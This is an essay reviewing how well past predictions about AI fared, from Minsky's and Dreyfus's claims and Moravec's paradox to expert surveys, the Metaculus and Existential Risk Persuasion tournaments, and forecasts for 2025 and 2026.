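In *Matter, Mind and Models*, first published in 1965, Minsky treated people's beliefs about their own minds as products of an incomplete model of themselves. He expected intelligent machines to be "as confused and as stubborn as men" about consciousness and free will. Language models do give confused answers about these subjects, but Minsky should get little credit for the prediction. They learned from a lot of writing by people who were confused about the same subjects, so they would probably talk this way whether or not they had any model of themselves.

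In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tried to get round this problem by checking a model's reports against something he controlled. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as shouting, produced inside the network. He then added that pattern while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and almost never reported one when he had added nothing. Copying human text can't explain these accurate reports, but most of the time the reports were wrong or missing. Accurate self-reports also aren't enough to show consciousness, since a thermostat with a display can accurately report its own temperature.

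Other results are harder to interpret. Cameron Berg and colleagues (2025) found that models claimed to have experiences more often when the researchers suppressed internal features associated with deception and role-play. Developers train models in how to talk about themselves, and suppressing those features may weaken that training, so the result doesn't establish that the models' usual denials are dishonest. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 gave estimates of 15 to 20% when asked in various ways how likely it was to be conscious. Anthropic trains its models on a document that treats the question as open, so these estimates may mostly reflect that training.

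### Which claims can get a score

| Claim | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A workspace program can do a personnel officer's job (Franklin, 2001) | None | In use by 2005 |
| Existing technology can produce a machine that believes it is conscious, using an attention schema (Graziano, 2017) | None | A simple agent without speech, 2021 |
| A cap will show what every neuron in a person's brain is doing (Minsky, 1998) | 2018 to 2048 | Not built; ratio above 1.4 for the early date |
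| Someone will find the signature of consciousness in the brain (Koch, 1998) | 2023 | Not found, by the bettors' own verdict; ratio above 1.1 |
| An AI system will be conscious, with a probability of about 25% (Chalmers, 2023) | About 2033 | No agreed way to tell |

The engineers mostly built what they had described, at least on a small scale, but they so rarely gave dates that we can't tell whether they underestimated how long it would take. The two claims that do have ratios are about reading brains. As for experience itself, Schwitzgebel notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. Judging the same machines, Chalmers's forecast has come true early by Hinton's criterion but may never do so by Seth's.

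Chalmers's forecast is still the most useful of the five, because he showed how he got it. He thought it reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that within a decade there would be AI systems with senses, bodies, models of themselves, a workspace and unified goals, which behaved about as flexibly as animals that people consider conscious. He also thought it reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that such systems would be conscious. Multiplying the two gives 25% or more. Forecasters can score the first estimate in 2033. If engineers build such systems before then, the combined estimate will rise to at least 50%, even though nobody will have learned anything new about whether machines can feel.

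## Why the estimates went wrong

Simon, Papert, Dostert and Lenat expected machines to gain abilities much sooner than they did, while Bar-Hillel and Piet Hut expected far too little progress. People have offered several explanations for such errors, usually after watching one field struggle. An explanation is more credible if it also fits fields its author was not thinking about, so the scored claims about vision, translation, games, proofs and common sense can help test these explanations.

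### Moravec's paradox

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), the roboticist Hans Moravec described two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University that ranked among the world's hundred best chess players, as long as somebody typed in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces on an ordinary board would have been complicated and unreliable. Moravec's paradox is the general claim that what people find hard is easy for machines, and the reverse. He explained it by evolution:

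1. For hundreds of millions of years, people and their ancestors survived by seeing and moving.
2. Competition therefore organised large parts of the brain to do both very efficiently.
3. Every person and most animals have these skills, so people take them for granted and think them easy.
4. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are not very good at it, but they had no competition until computers arrived.
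5. So a machine has far more to match in perception and movement than in reasoning.

Step 3 fits the M.I.T. vision project well. Papert allowed about eight weeks to go from recognising plain bricks to recognising cups, probably because he could recognise a cup himself without noticing how he did it.

The move from step 4 to step 5 is weaker. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a 1988 passage in which Moravec himself wrote that reasoning works only because older, unconscious knowledge supports it. If so, reasoning should be easy for a machine only when someone has defined the task so that it doesn't require that knowledge. Chess meets this condition because its rules state everything that matters, but deciding whether to walk or drive to a car wash depends on the unstated fact that the car has to be there.

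Step 2 also needs correcting. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, as Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, but the human genome has only about three billion base pairs, which fit in less than one gigabyte. Genes therefore can't contain the details of how to see, and evolution could only produce a brain that learns to see quickly. Erdil keeps the evolutionary argument but limits it to skills that are both old and strongly favoured by natural selection. Basic communication is old, but he thinks being good at it brought little advantage while everyone else was bad at it. On his account, this is why fluent chatbots came before capable robots.

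The dates on which machines gained each ability only weakly support the paradox. People find it hard to become chess champion, become Go champion or prove an important theorem, but easy to name everyday objects or work out what "it" means in the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase. If the paradox held, machines would have done each of the three hard things before each of the two easy ones, which makes six comparisons. If the dates are 1997, 2016 and 2026 for the hard things, and 2012 and 2019 for the easy ones, this order holds in three of the six, no better than a coin toss. If the 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture counts as the important theorem, it holds in five.

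These five abilities are also a biased sample. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made this objection in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026). Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers rarely discuss either kind. If there were 400 tasks, 100 in each of the four combinations of easy and hard, a task's difficulty for people would not predict its difficulty for machines. But someone who left out the 200 that are easy for both or hard for both would find that every remaining task fits the paradox, being easy for people and hard for machines or the reverse.

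A forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, attributes the same selection to memory, because people forget results that match their expectations. Protein folding, one of its examples of a task that is hard for both people and computers, is a poor choice because DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of most proteins well since 2020.

Language models don't fit the paradox well, because they learned some of the "easy" abilities and not others. In 2021 Mitchell listed holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the hardest challenges for machines. The following year ChatGPT could do the first passably, but not the second. The number of training examples may explain this better than evolution does. People had already written an enormous amount of text, but nobody had recorded hand and leg movements on anything like that scale. The same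 explanation fits object naming, which improved sharply soon after researchers had labelled more than a million photographs.

Moravec's paradox is still useful as a warning that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines, but it did not make his own dates reliable. In 1991 he expected that robots able to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients would arrive between 2000 and 2010. In 2026 Narayanan was still asking when household robots would load dishwashers, so the delay ratio is at least 1.8 even for the late end of Moravec's range.

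### The first-step fallacy

The first-step fallacy is the mistake of treating an early success as the first part of a continuous path to the goal. According to Mitchell, Bar-Hillel coined the term, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most use of the idea. Brey (2001) recounts that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, hired Dreyfus to assess the AI research led by Newell and Simon. Dreyfus presented his assessment in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

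The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon. He found that in game playing, problem solving and translation, early success with simple tasks was followed by confident forecasts and then very little progress. He thought these three fields could not get much further without pattern recognition, which had not had even an easy early success.

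Dreyfus's most striking example is a geometry program by Herbert Gelernter, which a reviewer praised for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus traced that proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Convincing examples are hard to find before the 2020s, so this probably took at least 20 times as long as predicted.

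Dreyfus also followed forecasts about machines that read print. In August 1957 the linguist Erwin Reifler expected a device within about two years that would read a whole page at a glance. Two years later, Bar-Hillel reported that the best estimates he knew of were five years for a reliable and versatile reading machine. A reasonable date for success is 1976, when Ray Kurzweil introduced a reading machine for blind people that could cope with most printed typefaces. The wait was about 9 times as long as Reifler expected, and 3.4 times as long as the estimate accepted by Bar-Hillel, the best-known sceptic about machine translation.

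The fallacy fits several of the other cases. Georgetown dropped its 1954 codes within a few years, M.I.T.'s methods for plain bricks did not extend to cups, and Cyc's first encyclopedia articles never led to a program that learned by reading. (Bar-Hillel's 80% fallacy is a related mistake, in which the path does continue but gets much steeper.)

Chess is an exception. An early program lost to a ten-year-old, and programmers got from there to Deep Blue over forty years while still searching trees of moves. They did it through better hardware, better evaluation of positions and small refinements.

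Dreyfus also missed a real first step, a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated and tested its own features for recognising patterns. He called it a relative success, but then dismissed it with the rest as rigid enumeration. It was the closest thing in his report to the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, although that network learned in a very different way.

How a method performs as the task grows is therefore a better guide to further progress than an early success alone. In chess, deeper search took a roughly predictable amount of extra computation, which faster computers supplied. In translation, Georgetown's rules became less useful as the vocabulary grew. Forecasters can check this while the work is still going on.

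### What Dreyfus got right and where he overreached

Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and said how far digital computers could get in each.

| Area | Examples | His view in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Programs could do it | They already did |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Programs could do them | They did |
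| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | Programs could do a little, by using rules of thumb to cut down the search | Search won at chess in 1997; search with learned networks won at Go in 2016 |
| Non-formal activity | Understanding ordinary language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | No program would work | Learned networks named everyday objects by 2012 and matched professional translators in most languages tested by 2025 |

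Wollowski's 2024 lecture slides *Alchemy and AI* rated neural networks above people in every area except problem solving. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make that exception much harder to defend.

Dreyfus was right about a good deal. In a record of a chess player thinking aloud, the player first notices that a rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon believed that players consider fewer than 100 positions per move, so Dreyfus argued that the player could not have found the rook by checking everything on the board. He called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out", and said that programs could only count out. AlphaGo's policy network later did something like zeroing in.

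He also saw why hand-written rules would fail on everyday problems. Someone betting on a horse can usually get by with its age, jockey and past results. But an allergy to goldenrod may slow the horse down, or a quarrel with the owner may have upset the jockey. Nobody can list all such facts in advance, and a program that had to check each one would never get as far as betting. Bar-Hillel had raised much the same objection to McCarthy's advice taker.

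Dreyfus's case against chess was weaker. He said programs could play checkers because forced captures and blocked pieces let them look as many as 20 moves ahead. The tree of moves in chess grows too fast for that, so a program has to ignore most of it, and he thought choosing what to ignore required a kind of awareness only people have. He admitted that this obstacle was practical, not logical, but still concluded that the difference in degree between the two games became a difference in kind. Papert replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that there was "nothing but muddle" in this explanation. By then an M.I.T. program, Mac Hack, had beaten Dreyfus. Deep Blue later overcame the obstacle mainly by searching far more positions, so a machine did not have to avoid the search as people do.

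Dreyfus overreached most in his claims about digital computers in general. He wrote that real progress with non-formal activity would need machines "of an entirely different sort". He borrowed Shannon's description of a computer whose parts have no simple, easily described functions and which naturally works with patterns and vague similarities. This describes neural networks rather well, but they run on digital chips. Dreyfus granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical device, including the brain. He rejected this in practice because nobody knew the brain's equations, and solving them would take far too long. A much cruder imitation of the brain turned out to be enough, and training found the right connection strengths, so nobody had to know them beforehand.

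*AI prediction case study 2*, by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, calls many of Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" and faults him for pushing them to extremes. A reader objected in the comments that someone who answers "never" to every question will look wise whenever progress stalls. This objection is a good reason not to trust Dreyfus's conclusions about dates, but it does not apply to his reasons, which were specific enough for events to confirm some and refute others.

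### Misleading names

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, complained in 1976 that his colleagues were misleading themselves with the names they gave their programs. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he imagines a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". By choosing that name, the programmer assumes what they ought to prove. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it understood something.

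His test works well on McCarthy's conscious robot. If the part of its memory called "consciousness" were called G0034, the description would be just as accurate, but it would no longer suggest that the robot is aware of anything. Stan Franklin took a similar precaution by putting "conscious" in quotation marks.

Benchmark names can mislead in the same way. By 2021 machines had outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and headlines announced that machines understood language better than people did. Mitchell objected that the benchmark tested only a narrow version of language understanding, and that programs could often succeed by using statistical shortcuts.

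Misleading names are a weaker explanation for wrong dates, since Papert and Dostert described their tasks plainly and were still much too optimistic. A dismissive name can also mislead. Someone who calls a language model a next-word predictor may conclude that it can't do anything else.

Mitchell includes such names, which McDermott called wishful mnemonics, among four fallacies behind overconfidence about AI:

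1. People assume that narrow abilities lie on a continuum with general intelligence, as when they hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution.
2. They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, as when DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", although charades was then much harder for AI.
3. They describe programs in human terms, as when an IBM executive said that the company's Watson program could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds.
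4. They assume that intelligence is all in the brain, as when Geoffrey Hinton suggested that machines would need roughly the brain's number of connections to understand documents as people do, and did not mention a body.

The scored cases count against Mitchell's claim that it is a fallacy to think intelligence doesn't need a body. The systems that succeeded at chess, Go, translation and proof had no bodies, and making networks larger helped a great deal with documents. Mitchell could still answer that some everyday errors, such as suggesting that someone walk to a car wash to get their car washed, come from never having had to move anything around. Machines that work in the physical world would be a better test, and optimists' forecasts about those machines have been less accurate.

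### Claims that depended on one method

Most of the claims of ease rested on the assumption that people would write the rules. Papert planned rules for recognising cylinders, Garvin wrote codes for Russian words, and Lenat's team entered facts by hand. Many of the claims of difficulty rested on the same assumption. Bar-Hillel thought nobody could write down everything a translator knows, and Levy doubted that programmers could extract enough knowledge from Go experts. The optimists were wrong because the rules never became good enough. The pessimists had expected this, but they also wrongly thought that nothing would replace the rules.

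Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser came closest to avoiding both mistakes. In a 1960 article that Dreyfus quotes, they wrote that a machine could get adequate features for recognising patterns only from a human programmer, and that no current program could generate its own. They correctly identified this restriction as what had to change, but they could "barely guess" how anyone would remove it and gave no date.

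Later experts could have known more. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind today's neural networks in the 1980s, before Moravec's 1988 book. But in 1991 Moravec listed neural networks among the decade's fads, which he said always produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems. Neural networks then stalled for about twenty years, until faster chips and much larger datasets became available.

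Moravec predicted the hardware well, although he backed the wrong software. In a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he estimated that imitating a human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. That made the personal computers of 1999 a million times too slow, and he expected two or three more decades of progress to close the gap. Erdil puts the brain's speed at between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations a second, and considers Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, similar in raw power. An H100 costs far more than a personal computer, but Moravec's estimate of the date was still good.

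Dependence on one method fits vision, translation, common sense and the early forecasts about Go. It does not explain every error:

- I. J. Good expected machines to learn through partly random networks, and was still too early by a factor of about three.
- Simon had the right basic method for chess, and missed by thirty years.
- Rémi Coulom wrote Go programs at a time when neural networks were already succeeding at vision, and his ten-year estimate was about five times too long.
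- Elon Musk promised in 2019 that more than a million cars would have full self-driving software within a year. His company was already using learned networks, but when Mitchell wrote in mid-2021 the promise was more than twice its allotted age and still unmet.

The explanation is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. A forecaster in 1960 who knew that a new method was needed still could not tell when someone would find it. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish achievements that need only hard work and resources, which people can schedule fairly well, from those that need an unexpected idea. As an example of the second kind, they give the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers, and ask how anyone could predict when mathematicians would solve it.

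### Abilities whose results a program can check

Narayanan suggests that AI became so good at chess partly because a program can play millions of games and find out immediately which ones it won. Nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way. This leads to the hypothesis that abilities whose results a program can check, such as games, proofs and computer code, should arrive sooner than sceptics expect, and that other abilities should stay disputed even after machines seem to have them.

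| Ability | Can a program check the result? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes, at the end of each game | About five times sooner than Hut or Coulom expected |
| Chess | Yes, in the same way | Four times later than Simon expected, and when Levy expected |
| Mathematical proof | Yes, if someone writes it in a formal language | 39 to 69 years after Simon's forecast, depending on what counts as important |
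| Replacing a faulty diode | Yes, but each attempt needs a robot and takes time | Expected by M.I.T. within three years in 1973; ratio above 10 |
| Translation | Poorly | Matched professionals in most languages tested in 2025, although Bar-Hillel had said it never would; annotators still disagree about quality |
| Everyday reasoning | Only for questions with fixed answers | Passed the Winograd test in 2019; researchers still dispute what that showed |
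| Consciousness | No | Disputed |

The first part of the hypothesis fits Go very well but fits proofs less well. Programs could check simple formal proofs in the 1950s, yet Gelernter's and Simon's forecasts were still wrong. An easy check speeds up progress only when a program can learn from the answers, as AlphaGo could and the Logic Theorist could not. The diode example shows that the time each attempt takes also matters, because a program can play a game of Go far faster than a robot can repair a circuit board.

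Predicting share prices is a clearer counterexample. A program can check its predictions every day, but Narayanan counts this among the problems on which AI has made essentially no progress. The likely reason is that past prices contain little reliable information about future ones, and other traders quickly exploit any useful pattern they find.

Being able to check an answer quickly does not guarantee being able to find one. Suppose a university has to fit its exams into a fixed number of time slots so that no student has two at once. A computer can check any proposed timetable in moments, and programs often do well on typical cases. But this problem is NP-complete, one of thousands for which nobody knows a method that finds an answer quickly in every case, and most experts think no such method exists.

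AI's progress in writing computer code appears to support the hypothesis, because a program can test code automatically, and by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. But none of the scored claims of difficulty is about code, so there is no sceptic's forecast to compare with this progress. Erdil's evolutionary argument also predicts the progress. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematical research relatively early, because people's ability at such work varies widely, and software also offers a great deal of training data.

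Novels would be a good test of the two explanations, because Erdil puts them on his early list too, but no program can reliably tell a good novel from a bad one. If critics come to agree within a few years that machines write excellent novels, that will favour Erdil's explanation.

The evidence fits the second part of the hypothesis better. Translation, common sense, consciousness and Simon's claim about music all remain disputed. But a check does not always end a dispute. The Winograd sentences had definite answers, yet researchers kept arguing about what a high score meant. People can also agree without an automatic check. Hardly anyone now denies that language models write fluent English, although no program can measure fluency perfectly.

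### When experts forecast well

The psychologist James Shanteau compared the conditions under which experts judge well and badly. Armstrong and colleagues conclude from his research that the nature of the task matters more than who the expert is. Experts do well when a task repeats, can be broken into parts and can be analyzed objectively, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. Forecasting when AI will gain an ability has almost none of these features.

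Forecasters get more practice when they learn the results quickly. Someone who forecasts rain every morning can check about 365 forecasts in a year, while someone who makes ten-year forecasts one after another can check about four in a career. Even when Simon's predictions could be checked, he did not get reliable feedback, because he graded them himself and gave himself three out of four.

The Dartmouth group had plenty of feedback about programming, but it came from tasks other than language and learning. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the group's members were used to turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and that they saw language and learning as more problems of this kind.

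Some of the better forecasts drew on feedback. Levy could watch chess programs improve from one tournament to the next before he named 1997. In 1968 Minsky and Papert forecast a block-copying robot for the following year. The robot was close to what they had already built, and their ratio was only about 1.7.

Papert's 1966 estimate was wrong despite its short deadline, and M.I.T. promised too much again in 1973 after seven years of difficulty with blocks. One likely reason is that these researchers were forecasting their own projects. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that people are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take if they are not directly involved in it. Papert, Dostert and Lenat were involved in the projects they made forecasts about, while Levy was not writing the program that would beat Kasparov.

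Armstrong and colleagues recommend breaking a forecast into parts, or asking experts to design a simple model and use its answer instead of their overall impression. This would have made Lenat's assumptions easier to check, since his five-year plan depended on how soon new articles would stop needing new concepts. It would have helped Coulom less, because his years of Go tournament results showed steady improvement by programs without deep neural networks. A model built from those results in 2014 would probably also have given about ten years.

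## What collections, surveys and tournaments show

Writers quote old predictions about AI mostly because they failed memorably. Simon's forecast that a computer would be chess champion by 1967 is far better known than Levy's correct forecast of 1997, and people still repeat Minsky's supposed forecast of three to eight years, although he may never have made it. The famous cases can show how badly forecasters went wrong, but finding out how often they did requires a set of forecasts chosen without regard to whether they came true.

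### Doubters who gave no dates

Optimists may also have had more reason than sceptics to publish their expectations. Muehlhauser points out that the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention how fast their authors expected progress to be. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers expect human-level machines within 20 years and the other 80 do not. If half of the optimists publish a date but only one in 20 of the sceptics does, the record will contain ten optimistic forecasts and four sceptical ones. A later reader would wrongly conclude that most of the field was optimistic.

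Informed doubt existed in 1961, as shown by the panel at which Shannon said that nobody could describe the brain in exact detail. John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, lectured on the limits of computers and began by admitting that he was no expert on them. Shannon thought Pierce's position was sound. He described a chart on which his friend Ed Moore had arranged scientists by how close they thought computers were to thinking. Moore had put Shannon slightly on the believers' side of the middle, and Shannon put Pierce almost exactly in the middle.

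John McCarthy called Pierce's general picture "almost completely false", because it assumed that computers would stay as they were. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy's points in turn. Minsky then offered some bets. He thought a properly programmed IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person, and could eventually read handwriting faster too. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that a 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

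When Pierce died in 2002, machines could read print but had nothing like broad human intelligence. Minsky, then 33, also said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016.

Pierce gave no date, so his doubts have no delay ratio and don't appear in any collection of forecasts. Shannon came closer to a forecast in 1963, when he said he expected remarkable advances from rules of thumb within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets in that time unless brain science made a breakthrough. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, had also been cautious in 1960, when he reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines working alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He thought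 people and computers might work as partners for ten years or for 500.

This is still weak evidence that most early researchers were sceptics. Muehlhauser looked for other pessimistic forecasts by AI scientists of the period and found none, though his search was short.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, made the best-known collection of AI predictions. They searched the online literature and found 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed the dates, and Armstrong and colleagues later summarised the results. The predictions showed no sign of converging. The standard deviation of predicted dates up to 2100 was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of all the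 predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, a tendency experts and non-experts shared.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that expert timelines are unreliable, which seems right. But the similar spread doesn't establish that experts are exactly as inaccurate as everyone else, because in 2012 most of the predicted dates were still ahead and the accuracy of those predictions couldn't be measured. The data do show that knowing the field did not make people agree. The predictions whose dates had already passed also looked much like the rest, which is a good reason to distrust the rest.

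Muehlhauser objects that the collection is not very diverse. He sorted 65 forecasts from a later version of it and found that 46 of them, about 70%, came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, and 18 were by a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s. The other 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by MIRI, which one of the 1990s futurists had co-founded. People in another network, such as academic machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts.

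The collection also contains only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computer power. A plot of the dates therefore compares a handful of founders with later futurists and doesn't show what most researchers thought in between.

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the surveyor chooses whom to ask. In 1972 Donald Michie, who had bet against Levy over chess, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% more than 50 years.

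The largest group of Michie's respondents was right, except perhaps on the most generous reading of human-level intelligence. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median forecast was about 42 years, or roughly 2014. On a strict criterion, that forecast has not come true after 54 years, so its delay ratio is above 1.3. The ratio for Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years is above 3.3. Michie's respondents gave no probabilities, so we can't check their calibration, but as a group they were much less wrong than the founders people quote. The next expert survey on the question that Muehlhauser knew of was from 2005.

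### The same 32 questions, six years apart

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. She asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of success would be 10%, 50% and 90%.

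Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median dates with events up to 2023. He counted six milestones that came earlier than expected and six that came later. The only milestone the respondents were 90% sure of that had not happened by then was AI beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. They correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay.

These good results were partly luck. Grace had asked about human-level AI in two ways. The median answer was 2061 when she asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 when she asked, after a list of particular jobs, about machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two descriptions mean nearly the same thing, so the 77-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view and made up a number on the spot.

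Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers, and the new predictions were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the median predicted date and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% range. Some had happened before the survey. For example, a program beat leading poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027.

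Respondents may have assumed that a question about a past event was a trick, so Alexander found a fairer test in milestones met after the survey ended. His judges decided that ChatGPT, which appeared about three months later, met five more milestones. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years, so the delay ratios are between 0.03 and 0.06.

Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the date. Someone who always says "six years" about an ability that arrives in 2022 will seem accurate if asked in 2016 but not if asked in 2022. The data partly support him. Over the six years between the surveys, the expected date of the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if people had given the same number of years each time, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. But the expected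 date for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal moved from 2066 to 2037, so at least on that subject the later group had responded to events.

### Tournaments with fixed questions

In a forecasting tournament, organisers write down in advance exactly what will settle each question, so nobody can reinterpret the success criterion afterwards. Because participants give probabilities, they get credit for having been unsure.

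Starting in 2019, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, ran such a tournament for Open Philanthropy on AI. It had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the results in June 2023, when 69 of the questions had a clear answer.

Prieto tested for bias by checking how much of each forecast's probability lay below the true value. If a forecast gave a 90% chance that a score would be below 60, and the score turned out to be 60, that question gets a value of 0.9. Over many questions, the values from unbiased forecasts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values bunched near 1 mean forecasters expected too little progress, and values bunched near 0 mean they expected too much.

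The values were spread evenly across all 69 questions because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error. Prieto warns that some questions had little to do with AI. The ones on computing power, for example, included the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

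The forecasts beat random guessing about 70% of the time. But their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of the same kind on Metaculus, so either AI is harder to forecast than most subjects or the organisers picked harder questions.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests.

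| Test | Probability specialists gave to the actual result | Probability superforecasters gave |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same advances in language models produced all four results, so together they are closer to one big surprise than to four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000. The superforecasters were the more surprised group, even though they had the best forecasting records.

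The participants were sometimes too optimistic about technology. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and members of both groups typically did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

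### Forecasts for 2025

By late 2024 some forecasters had begun to expect faster progress. In a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the results. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Subject | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
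|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's level | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
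| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but slightly less impressive than they look, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered late had a smaller increase left to predict. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

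The large miss was on revenue, which forecasts put too low, partly because they started from an outdated figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, the reverse of what people usually accuse AI optimists of.

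The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat. But the high rating also applied if a model gave meaningful help to people with basic training, and these respondents underestimated how soon that would happen.

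### What happened in 2026

The largest continuing survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its 339 experts come from universities, companies and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast how long a task AI could do by the end of the year. The research organisation METR measures task length as the time a human expert needs, and counts software tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3.1 hours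 on 8 May, so more than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected by December had happened before the survey closed.

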